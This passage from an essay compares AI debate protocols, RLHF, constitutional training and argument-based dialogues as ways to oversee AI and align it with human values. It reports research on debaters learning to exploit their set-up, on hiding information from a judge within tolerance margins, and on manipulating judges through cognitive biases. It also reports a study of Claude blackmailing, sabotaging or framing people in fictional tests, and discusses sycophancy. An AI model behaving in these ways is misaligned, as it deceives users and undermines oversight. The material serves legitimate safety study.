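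*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or chooses a subclaim to dispute. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If Alice had said exactly 50 papers were correct and supported the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find that error. He could instead win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

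The chances multiply across rounds, so with three rounds like this, a debate would end on a false subclaim at least one time in 64. Repeating it a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the lie, while checking everything would mean examining 99³ subclaims, or nearly a million. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, but in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does. The new guarantee also covers each individual question, while the older one held only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

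Modgil's dialogues have no equivalent of the sensitivity rule. An argument that needs all fifty of its premises to be true is as sensitive as an argument of that size can be, so under that rule Bob could have it rejected. In Modgil's system, the same argument is justified unless somebody defeats it.

These theorems show that honesty is a winning strategy, but training may not find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models checking the final subclaims. The prover and estimator learnt to exploit weaknesses in the set-up or to exchange uninformative messages. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but larger models might still do better. Both debaters started from a model with only 1 billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training.

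A correct verdict may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways and may choose one that serves some other purpose. They study doubly-efficient debate, where a debater repeatedly estimates probabilities and loses a challenge only if an estimate is off by more than a set margin. By skewing its estimates slightly within that margin, the debater can pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing the verdict. Checking for a persistent skew across rounds reduces the problem but gives the judge more work. The assistant with the Miami commission is an everyday example of this problem, and a second debater would not necessarily catch it.

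### How well people judge

The early experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In one experiment, described by Michael (2024) in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The judges answered questions about short stories that they could not read, while the debaters could show them verified quotations. The judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

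Experiments in 2024 with AI debaters gave similar results on the same kind of task, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. But Google DeepMind found no benefit when a weaker language model judged stronger ones on tasks without a hidden text. The advantage may therefore have come largely from the quotations, which the judges could rely on.

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges again. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judges answered before and after the exchange. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The different starting levels make the two conditions somewhat harder to compare. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily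 be chance (p = 1.0).

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway the verdict. Each of the 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 68 debates were based on four stories. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon or preferring longer answers. Participants earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

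The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study does not show which techniques work.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. This probably makes the effect larger than that of a typical attempt, although debaters in training would also be searching for whatever sways the judge. More importantly, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to expose misleading tactics. The study shows that judges are vulnerable to manipulation when nobody exposes it, but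 not how much an objection would help.

Modgil's method would remove some of this influence, since padding an argument does not change which other arguments defeat it. But the user still has to decide which premises to challenge, and confident jargon might discourage them from challenging any.

### Adding formal argument to oversight

Some recent systems bring the two approaches closer together. *GRASP* (2026) ranks the arguments in a debate by how well they withstand attacks. An argument ranks higher if other arguments counter the attacks on it, regardless of whether it is true or persuasive. This is similar to how Modgil evaluates arguments, and both methods can favour a false argument that goes unchallenged.

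*Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, ACL 2026) describes the system that comes closest to combining these approaches. Two expert models defend competing answers, and a weaker model that does not see the original material uses dialectical argumentation to choose between them. The experts argue only for answers they believe, so they debate only when they disagree. Across six tasks, including multilingual and visual ones, this method consistently outperformed a single expert. Training the experts on the weaker model's judgements also improved their reasoning.

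Limiting the experts to answers they believe brings the system closer to an inquiry, but it again assumes that they report their beliefs sincerely, which a deceptive model would not do. The winner also still depends on a model's judgment rather than on which arguments defeat which others.

### What debate would leave unsolved

Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, remains cautious about debate. Although he co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, he told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He expects the problem to affect any method in which AI systems help supervise stronger ones, including constitutional training. He also said that current models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines, so experiments on them may reveal little about superhuman debaters. He still includes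 scalable oversight among his best bets, along with research on how models learn and on the personas they adopt.

Michael raises a different objection, that debate gives no reliable way to reward the right answer when people ask a model what to do. Training a model to be truthful through debate may therefore not solve alignment. An outside judge can check whether the AI followed a person's instructions, but those instructions may not express what the person wanted. Letting that person be the judge helps only partly, because the debaters must already understand the person's values to know which arguments are relevant. In the holiday debate, somebody has to guess that the user cares about labour practices, whereas the assistant in Modgil's dialogue finds out by asking.

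People can also be wrong about what they want, and no idealised version of them is available to judge. Michael proposes experiments in which an AI helps someone reflect on their preferences and describe them better, and the person then compares the new description with their original view. This is very close to Modgil's value deliberation. Michael adds that the experiments would require an account of which changes of mind count as manipulation.

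## Where the values come from: ratings, written principles or reasons

Any method that draws a machine's values from people raises Michael's question about which changes of mind count as manipulation. RLHF collects ratings, constitutional training starts from written principles, and Modgil's dialogues collect reasons.

### Learning from ratings

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

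P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function, which gives a chance of 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Finally, the developers train the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose that raters compare a recommendation of Miami with one of Dubai, and 60% pick Miami. The reward model fits this by scoring Miami higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that half of Miami's supporters object to Dubai's labour practices and the other half want a shorter flight. If Dubai then reformed its labour laws and the objectors switched, only 30% would prefer Miami, and the correct gap would be −0.85. This change can't be predicted from the original 0.41, which depends only on how many raters chose each city and not on their reasons.

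With more comparisons, covering enough destinations, the reward model could learn that raters tend to prefer other places to those with bad labour records. But it could distinguish the effect of labour records from that of flight length only if the raters also saw nearby places with bad records or distant places with good ones.

The last stage of training can also exaggerate a majority preference. If the original model recommended the two resorts equally often and the penalty has weight β, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of Miami by e^(0.41/β). When β is 1, it recommends Miami 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred Miami. When β is 0.1, it recommends Miami about 98% of the time, and the 40% who preferred Dubai have almost no influence.

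In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that the raters are usually a small group of paid contractors, who take instructions from an even smaller group of company employees. It is also very difficult to trace how any one comparison affected the model's answers.

### Does Modgil's criticism apply to ratings?

Modgil objected to learning values from behaviour because people often behave badly and often do not know what to think. The objection about bad behaviour is weaker against ratings, since a smoker who keeps buying cigarettes can still prefer an answer that would help them quit. Raters also judge what the AI should do, whereas behaviour shows only what people do. This matters because, as Chen and Xie (2026) point out in *The Alignment Target Problem*, people do not always judge humans and AI systems by the same standards.

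In RLHF, a rater who has not made up their mind about embryo research still has to pick one of two answers about it, and the reward model treats that choice like any other. Szabo and Modgil make a similar point about simulated dilemmas of a kind people rarely meet in daily life. People may lack confidence in their judgements about these dilemmas and may want to hear arguments before deciding, so Szabo and Modgil suggest supplying arguments while people are making the judgements. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the more general assumption that preferences are concrete expressions of values.

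Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Training on their choices can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If, 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one that disagrees, agreement adds 0.41 to an answer's score, the same amount as Miami did.

Sycophancy would be a particular problem for Modgil's method. In the roadmap's abortion dialogue, the machine answers one of the user's reasons with just "So?", and in a variant it shows that the user has contradicted themselves. Many raters would probably give such an assistant low ratings, so a model trained on those ratings might be badly suited to challenging users in this way.

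Developers can reduce sycophancy with further training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But a benchmark requires some agreement on what the model should have said, which is easier to reach when a user has a fact wrong than when the user and the model disagree about abortion.

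### Learning from written principles

Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced many of the human ratings with an AI's judgements. In the original version, the model answered a prompt, criticised its own answer using a written principle, and revised it. Anthropic trained the model on the revised answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model, as RLHF does with human choices.

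A principle about workers' rights would favour Miami while Dubai's labour practices were bad, and could favour Dubai once they improved. The score of 0.41 leaves out this dependence on labour practices. But the principle does not settle how much workers' rights should count against a cheaper hotel, or whether this user agrees. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that such principles are usually too vague to guide behaviour. The principles that a 2023 project drew from the public included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

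Anthropic has since moved towards explaining its principles. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude, both on examples and in reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, emphasises that the document gives reasons for these values, and calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave.

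### Do reasons make a difference?

The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. Selecting the examples that the RLHF reward model scored highest worked even less well, probably because its scores were unreliable in such unfamiliar situations.

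When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then got the same result from a dataset one twenty-eighth of that size, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without the rewriting the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

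This supports Modgil's view that a reason conveys more than a choice. However, the reasons came from Claude and followed Anthropic's principles, and no user challenged them. Claude's stated reasons may also differ from what drove its decisions. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they may have learnt about the values without fully adopting them.

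It is also unclear how far the training carries over to new situations. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores but not results on broader audits. The advice dataset did better on the audits, and Anthropic reports that teaching a model the content of its specification improves how later alignment training generalises. But predicting the effects of training remains an open problem, which Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists among the reasons Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

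### Who can object

| Method | What it records | In the holiday example | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A choice between two answers | 60% of raters picked Miami | Raters, by choosing differently |
| Constitutional training | A general principle, sometimes with reasons | Take workers' rights into account | Anyone who reads the published text, but the developer decides |
| Modgil's dialogue | A reason given in one case | Amnesty reports unethical labour practices in Dubai | The user and the machine, during the conversation |

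Dialogue lets the user object when it matters. A user can also argue with Claude about one of its principles, but even a good argument leaves the constitution the same until Anthropic changes it. But a dialogue gives a say only to the people in it. The hotel workers in Dubai have a large stake in the decision but no part in the conversation. A developer could at least recruit raters like them or consult them about a constitution.

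Klingefjord and colleagues tried a method between a constitution and a dialogue, called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about what they would want an AI to consider in a particular situation and writes up each person's answer as a "values card". Participants then compare cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a graph that links values to ones judged wiser.

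A value here means something that guides a person's choices and that they care about for its own sake. When choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you might want it to be open and to be a place where you can talk intimately, but only the second wish expresses a value. The interviews are meant to find the values behind slogans in the same way. For advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, the criterion on one card is whether the AI can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. On another, it is whether the AI can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. An AI could do both, although people who call themselves "pro-choice" and people who defer to a religious leader might expect to disagree.

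In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not voted their value the wisest. Women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often supplied the values that ranked highest. The results are encouraging, but they mostly measure satisfaction with the process. Participants also said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them, though the chatbot may have suggested some of it. Unlike the user in Modgil's dialogues, no participant had to justify a ranking.

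Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. Later results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that one way to do it is to write the documents and advice to fit the winning values cards instead of a company's constitution.

### Changing a user's mind

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues rely on the machine to explore ethical views with the user without pushing for one, but exploring and pushing are hard to separate in practice. The user who exempted killers from the right to life could equally have stopped supporting the death penalty. If the machine had asked about embryos left over from fertility treatment, it would have challenged a different belief. All of these are fair questions, but the choice of question affects which belief the user revises.

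The rules for winning add to the pressure, because unanswered objections count against a claim and a machine with far more information will rarely run out of arguments first. A user might treat losing as a reason to change their mind, even if they lost only because they didn't know enough to reply.

A machine might also win people over through its wording rather than its arguments. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, speeches that exploited cognitive biases swayed people's verdicts on a detective story that had a right answer. Questions of value have no such answer to check against, although people may hold their basic values more firmly than a view about a fictional crime.

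It is fine for people to change their minds because of a good argument, but there is a danger that their conclusions will depend on what the machine favours. One could test whether the dialogue rules limit a machine to exploring by secretly instructing two assistants to favour opposite conclusions. If users' final views depended on which assistant they got, the rules would not be enough.

### When users disagree

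A personal assistant can follow its user's values, but a firefighting robot has to serve a whole city. The roadmap does not explain how to combine the results of dialogues with different people. Modgil's work on moral uncertainty covers this step, but starts from numerical scores.

In the earlier firefighting example, a weighted sum of scores let a theory with 1% support determine what the robot did. Szabo and colleagues prove that, under such a sum, a theory can settle the ranking however small its support, if its scores are extreme enough. One remedy is to trim the highest and lowest scores, up to, say, 10% of the support at each end, so that groups smaller than this cannot systematically determine the result. Ranking by the weighted median protects against any minority, but a theory with more than half the support then determines everything, even if its choice is catastrophic according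 to the others. Szabo and colleagues favour moderate trimming as a compromise. RLHF with a weak penalty has much the same drawback as the median, since a 60% majority can determine almost every answer.

In the sequel, Szabo and Modgil adjust each theory's weight to the situation. Suppose act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, has a weight of 60% and scores the left room at 1 and the right room at 0. Another theory, with a weight of 40%, follows moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. It scores the left room at 4 and the right at 3. The robot is bad at calculating consequences, but the second theory has a simple rule that covers the right room, so its weight rises to 87% for that room and stays at 40% for the left. The totals are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right even though both theories prefer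 left.

Szabo and Modgil defend this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. But the reversal depends on how high each theory's scores are overall, not only on which room it prefers. Adding 4 to both of act utilitarianism's scores would not change its preference, yet the left room would then win by 4.6 to 3.13. The framework treats these levels as comparable between theories, and it is hard to see how people with different ethical views would agree on them.

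Dialogue could at least show what people disagree about. In 2017 Modgil described prototype websites that present a policy as an argument for action and invite citizens to accept or reject its assumptions. If two people disagree about abortion law because only one thinks legal abortion reduces poverty, evidence might settle the disagreement. But if they rank the right to life and the right to choose differently, somebody still has to decide how to combine their views, which is itself an ethical decision.

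### Getting values from a dialogue into a model

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect AI systems to learn the values that users express and apply them later, but they do not propose a training method. Their technical suggestions are mainly ways to prompt models to reason well and help them remember long conversations.

A personal assistant might only need to remember its user's reasons. In an example from Szabo and Modgil, an assistant called PAL offers Sally holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and she prefers Malaga because its carbon footprint is smaller. PAL reminds her that she has previously preferred better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be gorgeous and she will hardly be in the hotel. If PAL stored this reason, it could infer that the hotel might matter more on a rainy city break. Sally could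 also read and correct what PAL had stored. But the stored reason would not help anyone else, and PAL might still apply it badly.

To change the model itself, a developer could use the dialogues as data for the other methods. For RLHF, each dialogue provides a choice, and the developer could use the reason behind it to write further comparisons, such as Miami against a Dubai with better labour practices, and have the user check a few. For constitutional training, the developer could turn the reasons into more specific principles, or into advice like that in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. Nobody has shown that users' reasons would work as well as the ones Claude wrote, and the developer would have to decide whose reasons should shape a model that everyone uses.

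To check whether a model has learnt the user's reason or only the choice, the developer could tell it that Dubai has reformed its labour laws and see whether it still recommends Miami.
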